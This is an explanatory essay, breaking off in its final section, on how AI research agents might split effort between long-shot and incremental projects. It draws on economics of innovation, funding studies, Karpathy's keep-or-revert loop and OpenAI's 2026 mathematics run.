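# How AI research agents should split effort between long shots and incremental problems

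## Long shots, incremental problems and research agents

AI research agents are AI systems that propose, run and interpret research with little or no human help at each step. Most are language models with access to tools, and they write code, submit computing jobs, read the results and decide what to try next. Such an agent can think of many more projects than anyone can pay to run, so a person or a rule has to determine which ones it works on. A large part of that decision is how to divide effort between long shots, which will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked, and incremental problems, which will probably be solved but matter only a little.

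A long shot is a project that is unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if it did. An incremental problem is close to existing work and offers a good chance of a modest result. An attempt is one complete try at a project, from plan to evaluated result. In *PrimeScientist*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) count the coding, experiments and analysis as part of an attempt.

Image recognition has examples of both kinds of project. The vision transformer, a standard design, cuts an image into patches and passes information between them with an operation called attention. Retuning the training settings of this kind of network, such as how quickly the learning rate rises at the start, is an incremental problem. Many people have done it, and searching patiently often raises accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. Removing attention between patches and still matching the standard networks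 is a long shot. Most published recipes assume this attention is present, so they offer little help to a designer who removes it, but success would give the field another family of networks.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) set a single agent to work on a network without patch-to-patch attention. After about ten weeks and 2,400 hours of time on GPUs, the processors that train such networks, the agent had a design that was usable on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, but fell short of the best published ones. The project looks like a long shot if judged by its bold question, which humans chose, but less so if judged by the agent's experiments. The agent ran roughly a hundred of them, each changing one thing, and many were highly incremental.

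Researchers call the judgment behind such choices research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define it as deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from the results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) also includes the choice of what to read. A LessWrong post, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, separates strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. Splitting effort between long shots and incremental problems is mostly a matter of strategic taste, which is harder to score. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that a researcher in open-ended work has to choose a direction before any checkable objective exists. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark gives the agent a fixed problem, so it measures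 only tactical taste.

### Three things people call risk

People who call a project risky may mean that it will probably fail, that the value of its results could vary widely, or that it differs greatly from earlier work. These properties often occur together, but not always, so a policy that targets one can miss the others.

A high chance of failure does not by itself give a project a wide spread of payoffs. Suppose a project succeeds with probability p, and is worth v if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Its average payoff is pv, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is v√(p(1 − p)). A project with a 5% chance of a payoff of 100 has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 22. A project with a 50% chance of a payoff of 10 has the same average but a standard deviation of 5. A project with a 5% chance of a payoff of 2 fails as often as the first, but its average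 is 0.1 and its standard deviation about 0.4. An agent that sought out low success rates for their own sake would take on many projects like the third, which are bad bets with hardly any spread.

Safdar and Saadeldin report that between the image-recognition agent's 14th and 42nd experiments, only 6 of 29 changes helped, and those 6 added 0.17 percentage points of accuracy on average. The changes were small variations on a design that the agent had already tuned heavily, so the success rate and the stakes were both low.

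A project's distance from earlier work describes its relation to the literature and doesn't directly measure its potential gains. Jaffe and Sherburn sort submissions on a four-step scale. "Tuned" work follows an existing recipe, "composed" work joins published components that nobody had combined before, "modified" work changes the structure of at least one component, and "invented" work contains a component with no precedent. A project near the bottom of this scale can still produce large gains. In the image-recognition project, the first change the agent kept added a feedforward layer, a standard part of transformers, to each block of the network. That change alone brought 21.4 of the 26.9 points of accuracy the agent eventually gained on CIFAR-10, a small image test.

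There is also some evidence on less obvious experiments. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments, each with a pass mark that the model set in advance. Other models then ran and judged the experiments. Those that the reviewers considered a non-obvious step beyond the paper met their pass marks less often than the rest, but the judges found them sound, valuable and new at least as often. Part of the gap in success may come from where the models set their pass marks, and a success rate means little without knowing them. Two models proposed two thirds of the less obvious experiments, and those two usually chose a stricter statistical test. In one case, four agents tested the same idea, and the reviewers read all four results as support for it. The three agents that had required a difference of 5 percentage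 points passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed.

### Exploration and exploitation

A laboratory with a working training method can spend the next month improving it or trying a method that nobody there has tried. These options are usually called exploitation and exploration, names that come from the organisation theorist James March. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) groups search, variation, experimentation, risk taking and discovery under exploration, and refinement, selection, efficiency and execution under exploitation. Exploration means trying options whose value is uncertain, and exploitation means using the option that looks best so far. An organisation needs both, but they draw on the same money and time.

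An organisation that only explores spends resources on experiments but gets few of the benefits, because it never develops its ideas far enough, while one that only exploits can settle on a mediocre practice and stay there. March thought the second danger was more likely because of differences in feedback. The returns from exploitation come soon, close by and with fair certainty, while those from exploration come later, are less certain and may go to somebody else. People who learn from experience therefore learn to exploit faster than they learn to explore. As they get better at the familiar activity, the alternatives look worse, even when one of them would be better after the same amount of practice.

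March built a small simulation to study the problem. In it, reality is a list of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. Fifty members of an organisation hold beliefs about these facts, and an official "code", which starts out blank, also comes to contain beliefs about them. In each period, where a member's belief differs from one in the code, the member adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability. The code in turn moves toward the majority belief among members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. Eventually everyone agrees, though not always on the truth. Across repeated runs, the final beliefs were most accurate when the code adopted members' beliefs quickly and members adopted the code's beliefs slowly. The code can improve only by drawing on members who deviate from it, and few remain when members conform quickly.

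This model shows how a whole group becomes worse off when each member sensibly copies a source that is usually better informed. Nobody in the model runs an experiment, so it cannot be used to work out what share of its budget a laboratory should spend on exploring.

Exploration also includes more than long shots. A five-minute test of an unfamiliar setting is exploration, and it takes almost no effort. Exploration and long shots overlap because most long shots are in areas where nobody knows the odds very well.

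### The keep-or-revert loop

Many research agents now work in a loop. They make a change, measure the result and keep the change only if it immediately improves on the best score so far. The best-known example is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small open-source project that gives an agent one GPU and a program that trains a small language model.

1. The agent reads `program.md`, a file of plain-language instructions that a human wrote and can revise.
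2. It edits `train.py`, the only file it may change. This file holds the design of the small model, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) and the training loop. The agent might change the number of layers or the batch size, or rewrite part of the architecture.
3. It runs the edited program, which trains the small model for exactly five minutes.
4. A fixed routine in a third file, `prepare.py`, scores the trained model in validation bits per byte, which is roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not see in training. Lower is better.
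5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

The fixed time limit makes very different edits comparable and allows about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the acceptance rule formally. The agent typically replaces the current program P with the edited program P′ when m(P′) − m(P) > ε, where m is the score, with its sign set so that higher is better, and ε is a small margin that guards against noise.

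*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Karpathy's own trial, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. The same changes sped up a larger model's training by 11%. Roughly 97% of the experiments led to nothing, but the exercise was still worthwhile because each failure took only a few minutes of machine time. Some critics said that companies had been using automated search to tune models for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code, look things up on the internet and learn from earlier experiments.

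The acceptance rule excludes long shots that have to lower the score before they raise it. Safdar and Saadeldin, whose agent followed the same rule, note that it amounts to greedy hill-climbing, in which the agent tries one change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves. Suppose that two edits would each lower the score by one point on their own but together would raise it by five. An agent that tests them separately reverts both and never finds the gain. The workflow also gives the agent no way to maintain several designs at once or return to an earlier fork. Any agent that follows it will look cautious, regardless of what the agent would do with more freedom. A single large edit can still be accepted if it improves the score immediately.

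### Why someone has to ration attempts

When experiments took a researcher weeks to set up, the supply of workable plans was a limit on research. Agents have largely removed that limit. Yu and colleagues observe that current agents can propose more directions than the available resources let them pursue, and that each attempt at one plan leaves fewer resources for the others. They treat choosing among plans as a sequential decision problem that depends on both the results so far and the remaining budget. Autoresearch has no step for choosing among plans, because every new attempt extends the current best version.

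Each attempt uses computing time and tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes and that providers charge for. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an agent had up to 40 hours on a single high-end GPU to work on a problem, and the best model cost an average of $282 per run. Human experts on the same tasks cost $9,123 per run, most of it for their time. At about a thirtieth of the price, teams can afford many more attempts, but they still have to choose which larger experiments to run. The image-recognition project ended with a design that was 0.26 percentage points better than the previous best. A full-length training run to confirm the improvement would have taken another week on high-end GPUs, and the team decided it was not worth the time.

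Someone also has to read the results. Autoresearch can run a hundred experiments in a night, and if a researcher spends five minutes on each, the reading takes more than eight hours. At the rates Jaffe and Sherburn use, $2.50 an hour for the GPU and $119 an hour for an expert, the machine time costs about $21 and the reading about $990. The five minutes are an assumption. A discarded change to a learning rate needs less time, but a surprising result from a long shot needs much more, because the reader has to work out whether it is a discovery or a bug.

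For now, people seem to do this rationing themselves. Kanke cites a risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

### Five views on the split

Some researchers want agents to take more long shots. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest requiring every k-th experiment to try a mechanism new to the project, whatever its estimated odds of success. Results like those of Karpathy's loop support small, checkable steps instead, because a quick and reliable score lets an agent fail hundreds of times and still make progress. Yu and colleagues would have the agent recompute the split as results arrive and the budget shrinks. Another proposal is to spread agents over different projects, as human science does with researchers. Strong and diverse tastes let a scientific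 community pursue several directions in depth at once, according to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). The remaining option is to let people keep choosing the problems, as Trehan and Chopra observe they still do today.

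## The case for taking more long shots

People who want research agents to attempt more long shots usually start by arguing that human scientists choose safer projects than society would want. A scientist needs grants to keep a laboratory open and recent results to win those grants, so a run of failures can end a career even if every project was a good bet. An agent has no laboratory or staff to lose, so on this view its designers have no reason to build the same caution into it.

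In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and they urged him to drop it. The NIH funded the grant anyway, and Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that gene targeting was feasible, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote that they were glad he had ignored the advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

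Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, retell this story and include Capecchi's comment that his funding would have stopped abruptly if the data had not come in time. The story is poor evidence about the odds of such a gamble succeeding, since nobody retells the story of a geneticist who made the same gamble and lost. But it does show that Capecchi risked his laboratory while much of the benefit went to other researchers, who have used the technique to learn what thousands of genes do.

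There is now broader evidence that funders penalise risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard grant, the R01, between 1980 and 2015. They used the resulting papers to measure each cycle's riskiness in four ways, and checked whether the NIH renewed the grant.

| Sign of risk in a grant's results | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest tenth |
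|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes, good or bad | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Work that disrupts earlier findings | 11.1 points lower |
| A move away from the scientist's own earlier topics | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics far from those of others in the field | 4.0 points lower |

These gaps probably understate the penalty, because the data exclude every proposal that the NIH initially rejected. Some penalty is reasonable. The first measure counts failures as well as breakthroughs, and a funder can reasonably decline to renew a project that failed. Scientists can also be overconfident about their own ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt still suspect that the penalty is too large, partly because later patents cite papers from risky renewed grants more often than papers from safe ones. But that comparison covers all renewed grants, and a better test would look at the risky proposals that narrowly missed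 renewal.

### Why an employer might pay for failure

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) works out how an employer should pay someone to explore. His model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. The employee can use an established method with a known success rate or a new method with an unknown one.

Suppose the established method succeeds 80% of the time, while the new method has a 70% chance of always working and a 30% chance of never working. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Manso.) An employee who uses the established method in both of two periods can expect 1.6 successes. One who tries the new method first can expect only 0.7 successes in the first period, but will then know whether it works. The employee can then keep using the new method if it works and go back to the established one if it doesn't. The expected number of successes in the second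 period is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, which brings the total to 1.64, slightly more than 1.6.

In general, let p be the success rate of the established method, q the expected success rate of the new method on its first try, and r its expected success rate once it has succeeded. Manso assumes that q < p < r. Exploring is worthwhile when q ≥ p/(1 + r − p), which in the example means a q of at least 67%. The gap between p and this threshold is the largest drop in first-try success rate worth accepting for the information gained.

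The employer sees only the results. Both methods take effort, and the employee can also shirk, which takes no effort but succeeds less often. Manso looks for the cheapest set of non-negative wages that makes the employee want to explore.

If the employer wants the established method, ordinary performance pay is best, with money for each success and nothing for failure. The cheapest contract for exploration is quite different:

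- An early success earns nothing at first. The established method is more likely to produce one, so a bonus would reward people for staying with it. By waiting, the employer also gets more evidence about which method the employee used.
- Two successes in a row earn a large payment.
- A failure followed by a success earns just enough to keep the employee working in the second period.
- A failure in the second period earns nothing, because paying for it would encourage shirking.
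- A failure in the first period sometimes earns a payment of its own.

The last of these payments makes sense when an early failure is good evidence of exploration. In the example, an employee who explores fails in the first period 30% of the time, compared with 20% for one who uses the established method, a ratio of 1.5. The explorer succeeds twice 70% of the time and the other employee 64%, a ratio of only 1.09. Manso calls exploration "radical" when early failure is at least as strong evidence of it as two successes, that is, when (1 − q)/(1 − p) ≥ qr/p². Even then, the employer pays for failure only if the new method takes enough extra effort to make the established one tempting. Employees who shirk also fail early, so the employer still has to offer the large payment for two successes.

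Economists use the term failure tolerance for an arrangement in which the employer commits to not penalising early failure and usually adds rewards for long-term success. An employee who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. In the radical case, even someone who fails twice can earn more than someone whose success was short-lived.

The employer needs to commit to pay over several periods. If it can set pay only one period at a time, a bonus for early success pushes people toward the established method, and a bonus for early failure pushes them toward shirking. Exploration then costs the employer more, and sometimes no series of short contracts can produce it. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also makes the established method more attractive. When people's preference for the established method is the main problem, the employer does best by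 promising to keep them on past the point where letting them go would save money. Employees also need prompt feedback, because they can't switch methods if they don't know that the first attempt failed.

Such promises are hard to believe in practice. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches. The team aimed for a 30% failure rate, but only 10% of its tests failed in the first year. Its leader explained that they were trying to sell themselves to the rest of the bank and that too many failures would get in the way.

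Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory, where people ran a simulated lemonade stand under different pay schemes. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended with the stand in its best location, compared with 60% on a fixed wage and 40% on ordinary performance pay. This supports the claim about incentives, but the participants took a much smaller gamble in moving a simulated stand than Capecchi did.

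### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from real science is Azoulay and colleagues' comparison of two American funders, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI, a private organisation, supports "people, not projects". It appointed most of the scientists in the study for five years at a time, let them change direction when they liked, and gave those it dropped two more years of funding to wind down. Its first review was also lenient. About 15% of investigators lost their appointment after the first term and 28% of the remainder after the second, and a strong publication record improved the chance of renewal only at the second review. NIH grants paid for a specified project, ran for shorter periods and were harder to renew after a failure.

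The study compares 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who mostly had to rely on the NIH. The HHMI group was already ahead before appointment, with an average of 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1% of their year, against 3.7 for the prize winners.

To correct for this head start, Azoulay and colleagues used each scientist's publications, funding, field and other traits to estimate the probability that HHMI would appoint them. They then gave more weight to prize winners with a higher probability. If the probability is P, the weight is proportional to P/(1 − P), so a prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They also dropped 49 scientists who had no plausible counterpart in the other group.

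The second step was a difference-in-differences analysis, which compared the change in each HHMI scientist's output after appointment with the change among the weighted prize winners over the same years. This removes any advantage that would have affected output equally before and after appointment, such as greater talent. It assumes that, without the appointments, output in the two groups would have moved in parallel.

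By this estimate, appointment raised a scientist's total papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also had about 35% more "flops", papers that ranked lower in citations than any the scientist had published before appointment. Their topics changed more, and a wider range of journals cited their work. The two groups published at similar rates for the first three years, and a gap opened only after four or five. That is roughly what one would expect if the HHMI scientists had spent the early years on uncertain projects. Azoulay told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

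The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they first appear. Someone who publishes 39% more papers will have more bad ones even if the quality of the work stays the same. The before-and-after method does not work for flops, because the earlier papers set the benchmark, so the fair comparison uses only the weights. On that comparison, total papers rose by about 26% and flops by 31% or 37%, depending on the weighting. The share of flops rose slightly, by less than the study can reliably detect. But many failed projects never lead to a paper, so a count of published flops misses them.

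### Selection, money and status

The obvious objection, which the blog Nintil makes at length, is that HHMI picked people who were about to do well anyway. HHMI's judges looked closely at each finalist's record and plans, while the statistical model of their decisions used only a few counts and background traits and explained about 16% of the variation in who got in. If the judges saw promise that those variables don't capture, the weights cannot correct for it. Nintil compares the prize winners to fund managers with five good years behind them. Some are skilled and some were lucky, and the lucky ones do worse afterwards, which makes a carefully chosen group look by comparison as if it had improved.

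Azoulay and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but argue that the two groups had been working on equally novel topics before appointment, and that universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not simply apply. Nintil answers that a university that knows what HHMI likes will nominate adventurous people.

The HHMI scientists' lead over the prize winners in top-1% papers widened after their appointment. Nintil notes that it grew only from 2.3 times as many before appointment to 2.7 times by the end of the study, but the later figure includes the earlier papers. Without those, HHMI scientists have about 12.5 top papers each and prize winners 4.2, a ratio of 3. The estimate of how much the appointment contributed depends heavily on the method. A plain before-and-after comparison gives a 44% increase in top papers, while a comparison that ignores selection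 gives 162%. The preferred estimate is 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 215%. The programme seems likely to have helped, but 96% is too precise a figure to quote as the effect of tolerating failure.

The difference in funding is a separate problem. Nintil puts HHMI's support at about $1 million a year per scientist, while an R01 grant averaged $225,000 in direct costs in 2007. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH money. Nintil also reviews an evaluation of the Pioneer award, the NIH's own programme of this type. Experts rated the winners' work as more important and innovative than that of similar R01 scientists, but the NIH would have got about twice as many papers by spending the same money on randomly chosen R01 grants. Neither evaluation reports major discoveries per dollar, which is the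 measure that matters for long shots.

Status seems to matter less. If a prestigious appointment drew citations regardless of the quality of the work, citations to the scientist's earlier papers should also jump. Azoulay and colleagues cite a separate study that found only a modest effect of this kind.

### Why the gamble rarely pays for the gambler

Two later studies examined whether scientists are cautious because caution benefits them. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used millions of biomedical abstracts to build a network of chemicals and the relationships between them. A paper could introduce a new chemical, connect known chemicals in a new way or return to a connection others had already studied. Papers that took either of the first two, more innovative approaches were rare. They were more likely to have a high impact,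 but the extra reward did not make up for the greater risk of publishing nothing.

Innovative papers can collect more citations than conservative ones even when the projects behind them do worse on average. Suppose, as an invented example, that a conservative project leads to a paper 80% of the time and the paper collects 10 citations, for an average of 8 per project. If an innovative paper collects 15 citations, the project behind it is the better choice only if it leads to a paper more than 53% of the time. Abstracts don't record projects that never led to a paper, so researchers have to infer the failure rate. That makes any conclusion about which kind of project is better less certain than the large number of papers suggests.

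Foster and colleagues studied prize winners in biomedicine and chemistry and concluded that scientists occasionally take long shots for a chance at extraordinary success. Someone who cares mainly about winning a major prize can reasonably do this even if long shots turn out worse on average than incremental work.

*Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) studies science as a whole rather than individual careers. It models a research problem as a possible link between two entities in a similar network. An entity with many links counts as important, and a problem is harder when it connects entities that are far apart. The researchers used three decades of papers and patents to infer which links scientists prefer to test, then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network.

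Scientists mostly built knowledge around molecules that were already important, and they became more conservative over time. This strategy was efficient for exploring a young field, and it suited careers that need steady output. In a mature field it was inefficient, and discovery went much faster in simulations where scientists took more risks and published their failures. The simulations measure progress by counting the links found between molecules, which is a rough measure because one link may lead to a drug and another to nothing. Still, they offer a reason why the best amount of risk for a field could differ from the best amount for each scientist in it.

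### What carries over to agents

Some of this argument doesn't apply when the researcher is an AI agent. Manso points out that if neither method requires any effort from the employee, the employer and the employee want the same thing and need no special contract. An agent doesn't find an unfamiliar method more tiring than a familiar one. Manso's contract also has to reward failure only because the employer cannot see what the employee did, whereas an agent's operator can record every command it runs. An operator who wants more exploration can ask for it directly, as in Safdar and Saadeldin's proposal to reserve every k-th experiment for a new mechanism.

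Developers can still make an agent cautious. If they score each attempt separately and train the agent on those scores, they are in effect giving it a series of one-period contracts. In the example above, the agent will learn to prefer the method that succeeds 80% of the time, even though starting with the other method gives more successes overall. A workflow built around a keep-or-revert loop has a similar effect.

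The case for long shots gets stronger when many agents share what they learn. Manso notes that a team should sacrifice more early output than an individual, because everyone benefits from one member's discovery. Suppose again that the established method succeeds 80% of the time, that the new one either always works or never does, and that one trial settles which. If N later tasks can use the answer, the trial is worthwhile when the chance that the new method works is at least 0.8/(1 + 0.2N). That threshold is 67% with one later task, 27% with ten, and less than 4% with a hundred. A laboratory that runs hundreds of copies of an agent could therefore justify bets that would be foolish for a single scientist. However, the calculation overstates the case for long shots, because a single failed trial seldom proves that an idea is hopeless.

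The operator can also absorb failures better than any one researcher. Azoulay and Greenblatt observe that a funder with many largely independent projects can bear more risk than the scientists who carry them out. The same is true of an operator who pays for a thousand attempts and cares only about the total result.

The Howard Hughes evidence carries over less easily to AI agents. HHMI gave freedom to a few people who had already shown excellent judgment, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to scientists in general. An agent with poor research taste could waste its budget if given the same freedom. The study supports tolerating the failures of researchers who choose problems well, but it doesn't test whether agents do.

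### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

In October 2026 OpenAI showed what can happen when attempts take little effort and nobody's career depends on them. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

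The model's success rate was 372 in 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 count as fully solved and that the model settled special cases of another 27%. The full-solution rate is therefore about 5.9%, or one in every 17 problems. At that rate, a mathematician who spent a year on each problem would wait about 17 years between solutions, and few could sustain a career that way. The rate also depends on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%.

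Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. The real total could be quite different, because the published average leaves out the failed attempts. But even $11,000 per problem is far less than some single problems have cost. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for its earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

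The returns were also very uneven, which is consistent with the argument for long shots. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the solved problems among the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems rank as most important. They consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. A few results like these can make up for thousands of failures.

Attempts that took little effort would have been much less useful without an easy way to recognise success. Suppose the model made real progress on 372 problems and failed on the other 3,628, and a reviewer mistakenly accepts one failed attempt in ten. The reviewer would then accept about 363 false results along with the 372 real ones, so nearly half of the accepted results would be wrong. With a success rate of 80%, the same reviewer would accept 3,200 real results and only 80 false ones. Long shots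 therefore need more accurate checking than problems with better odds.

Mathematical proofs can be checked with unusual accuracy. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer verifies every step, so a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Mathematicians have to read the rest more carefully. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs.

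Someone has to read a correct proof before it can lead to anything else. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them, some practical. He allowed that people might leave even that work to AI. If people do the reading, attempting everything can produce discoveries faster than anyone can absorb them.

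The run is good evidence that many long shots are worth attempting in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about how an agent should choose its own problems, because OpenAI supplied them and the model never had to choose between a famous conjecture and an easier question. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, adds that OpenAI disclosed too little about its procedure to show whether the result generalises beyond mathematics. Even if it does, a biologist with 4,000 proposed drug targets would have to test them in cells and animals, and would spend most of the budget finding out which ones fail.

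## The case for small steps that can be checked

A biologist with thousands of possible drug targets has plenty of ideas but not enough evidence. Many fields are in the same position, and in them the argument for long shots is much weaker. Results close to existing knowledge are easier to verify, and other researchers can build on them sooner. Ease of verification matters because agents can write far more reports than experts have time to read. Agents also do their worst work when they have no quick way to measure whether an idea is working. On this view, agents should work mostly on incremental problems with a clear test of success, like the five-minute training runs in Karpathy's loop, and only rarely on long shots.

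### How novel a question should be

The economics paper *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out how far from existing knowledge researchers should look. The model places all research questions on a line. Each question has one answer, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so every known answer helps people guess others nearby. An earlier draft of the paper uses proteins as an example. Proteins with similar amino-acid sequences usually fold into similar shapes, so each shape that biologists determine helps them predict others.

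Guesses get worse with distance from known answers. Formally, the answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path that can wander further the longer it runs. Beyond the last known answer, the variance of a guess, a measure of its uncertainty, equals the distance d to that answer. In a gap of length X between two known answers, a guess at distance d from either one has a smaller variance, d(X − d)/X, because the answers on both sides constrain it.

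Society can act on its best guess about a question or do nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting is worth 1 − σ²/q on average, where σ² is the variance of the guess and q is the amount of uncertainty that society will tolerate. The benefit of a discovery is the total improvement in these payoffs across all questions. For a discovery beyond the frontier, at a distance of up to 4q, it comes to d − d²/(6q). (A longer formula covers greater distances.) With q set to 1, the benefit rises and then falls:

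| Distance from existing knowledge | Benefit of the discovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.15 |
| Very large | Close to 1 |

A discovery very close to existing knowledge adds little, because people could already guess the answer well. A more distant one lets them make useful guesses about all the questions in between, but each guess is less precise. Beyond a distance of 3, the loss of precision outweighs the benefit of covering more questions. A very distant discovery helps people guess the answers only to questions close to it.

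Distant questions are also harder to answer. In the model, a researcher searches a range of possible answers and succeeds if the true one lies within it. For a given chance of success, the range has to be wider when the initial guess is less certain. The effort required is proportional to the variance of that guess, so a question twice as far beyond the frontier takes twice as much effort. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 90% takes about six times as much effort at any distance.

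A researcher who bears these costs chooses a distance between 2 and 3, and sometimes fails. Knowledge then grows one moderate step at a time. This supports moderate steps but not tiny ones, since a discovery at a distance of 0.1 is worth only about 0.1. Carnehl and Schneider conclude that researchers choose questions that are too narrow and fail too often, because they bear the search costs themselves and get no credit for making later work easier.

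### When a moonshot helps

The same model gives a reason to attempt an occasional moonshot, which Carnehl and Schneider define as a discovery beyond the distance with the largest immediate benefit. With q again set to 1, a discovery at a distance of 6 instead of 3 has an immediate benefit of 1.15 instead of 1.5. But the next researcher can then work halfway between the old knowledge and the new discovery, drawing on both. The variance there is 1.5, half the variance at a distance of 3 beyond the frontier, so the same chance of success costs half as much. If this second project succeeds, it adds 1.85, bringing the total benefit to 3.

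Without the moonshot, the second researcher would take another step of between 2 and 3 beyond the frontier. Success would bring the total to between 2.83 and 3, but failure would be more likely. The moonshot therefore leaves society worse off at first but may make up for the loss later.

This works only if the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. If research costs nothing, researchers already take steps of the ideal length. If it is very expensive, probably nobody will fill the gap that the moonshot leaves. *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) confirms the first point in a two-period version of the model without research costs, where the best plan is never to leap ahead and then go back to fill the gap. Two ordinary steps of length 3 also add up to a value of 3, without the early loss.

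A funder that can launch moonshots only occasionally should usually finish connecting the last one to existing knowledge before starting another, at least when later research is likely to succeed. Similarly, a laboratory that runs agents should probably follow a successful long shot with a batch of incremental problems around it.

The model probably overstates the need for moonshots because its researchers cannot see earlier failures. Once one of them fails, all the others repeat the same attempt. Part of a moonshot's value in the model is that it makes this dead end less likely. Agents that share a log of failed attempts can try something else instead.

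Carnehl and Schneider's model also leaves out the main attraction of long shots, which is the chance of a discovery worth far more than the others. In the model, a discovery's benefit depends on where the question lies, not on what the answer turns out to be, and even the best discovery is worth less than twice as much as a completely isolated one. In OpenAI's mathematics run, by contrast, a few results mattered far more than the rest. Carnehl and Schneider leave discoveries that open up new fields to a supplement. Their main model is a good guide to choosing among ordinary projects, but it cannot rule out a gamble on something a hundred times as valuable.

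*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) adds an AI tool that perfectly answers any question between two known results if they are close enough together. If scientists know how a drug works at doses of 10 and 50 milligrams, the tool can predict its effect at 30 but not at 100. A new discovery within the tool's range has a value equal to its full distance from existing knowledge, because the tool removes all the uncertainty in between.

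Suppose that research costs almost nothing and q is still 1. The best step without AI is then 3, for a benefit of 1.5. A tool with a range of 1 makes no difference, because a step short enough to use it is worth only 1. With a range of 2, a step of 2 is worth 2, so scientists shorten their steps to use the tool. With a range of 4, they take longer steps than they would without AI. Improving AI can therefore make research less adventurous at first and more adventurous later, though Gans regards the shorter steps as an efficient use of the tool. In a newer version, Gans also considers AI that helps the scientists themselves. This kind of AI lowers the cost of work in established areas and so encourages more of it.

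Both versions assume that AI can only fill gaps between known results. That assumption no longer holds in mathematics, where OpenAI's model settled open problems by itself.

### What agents do without a score

Agents have made fast progress on problems that can be scored automatically, such as making AI systems run more efficiently. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect this to continue, but argue that agents still struggle when nobody can tell straight away whether an idea is working.

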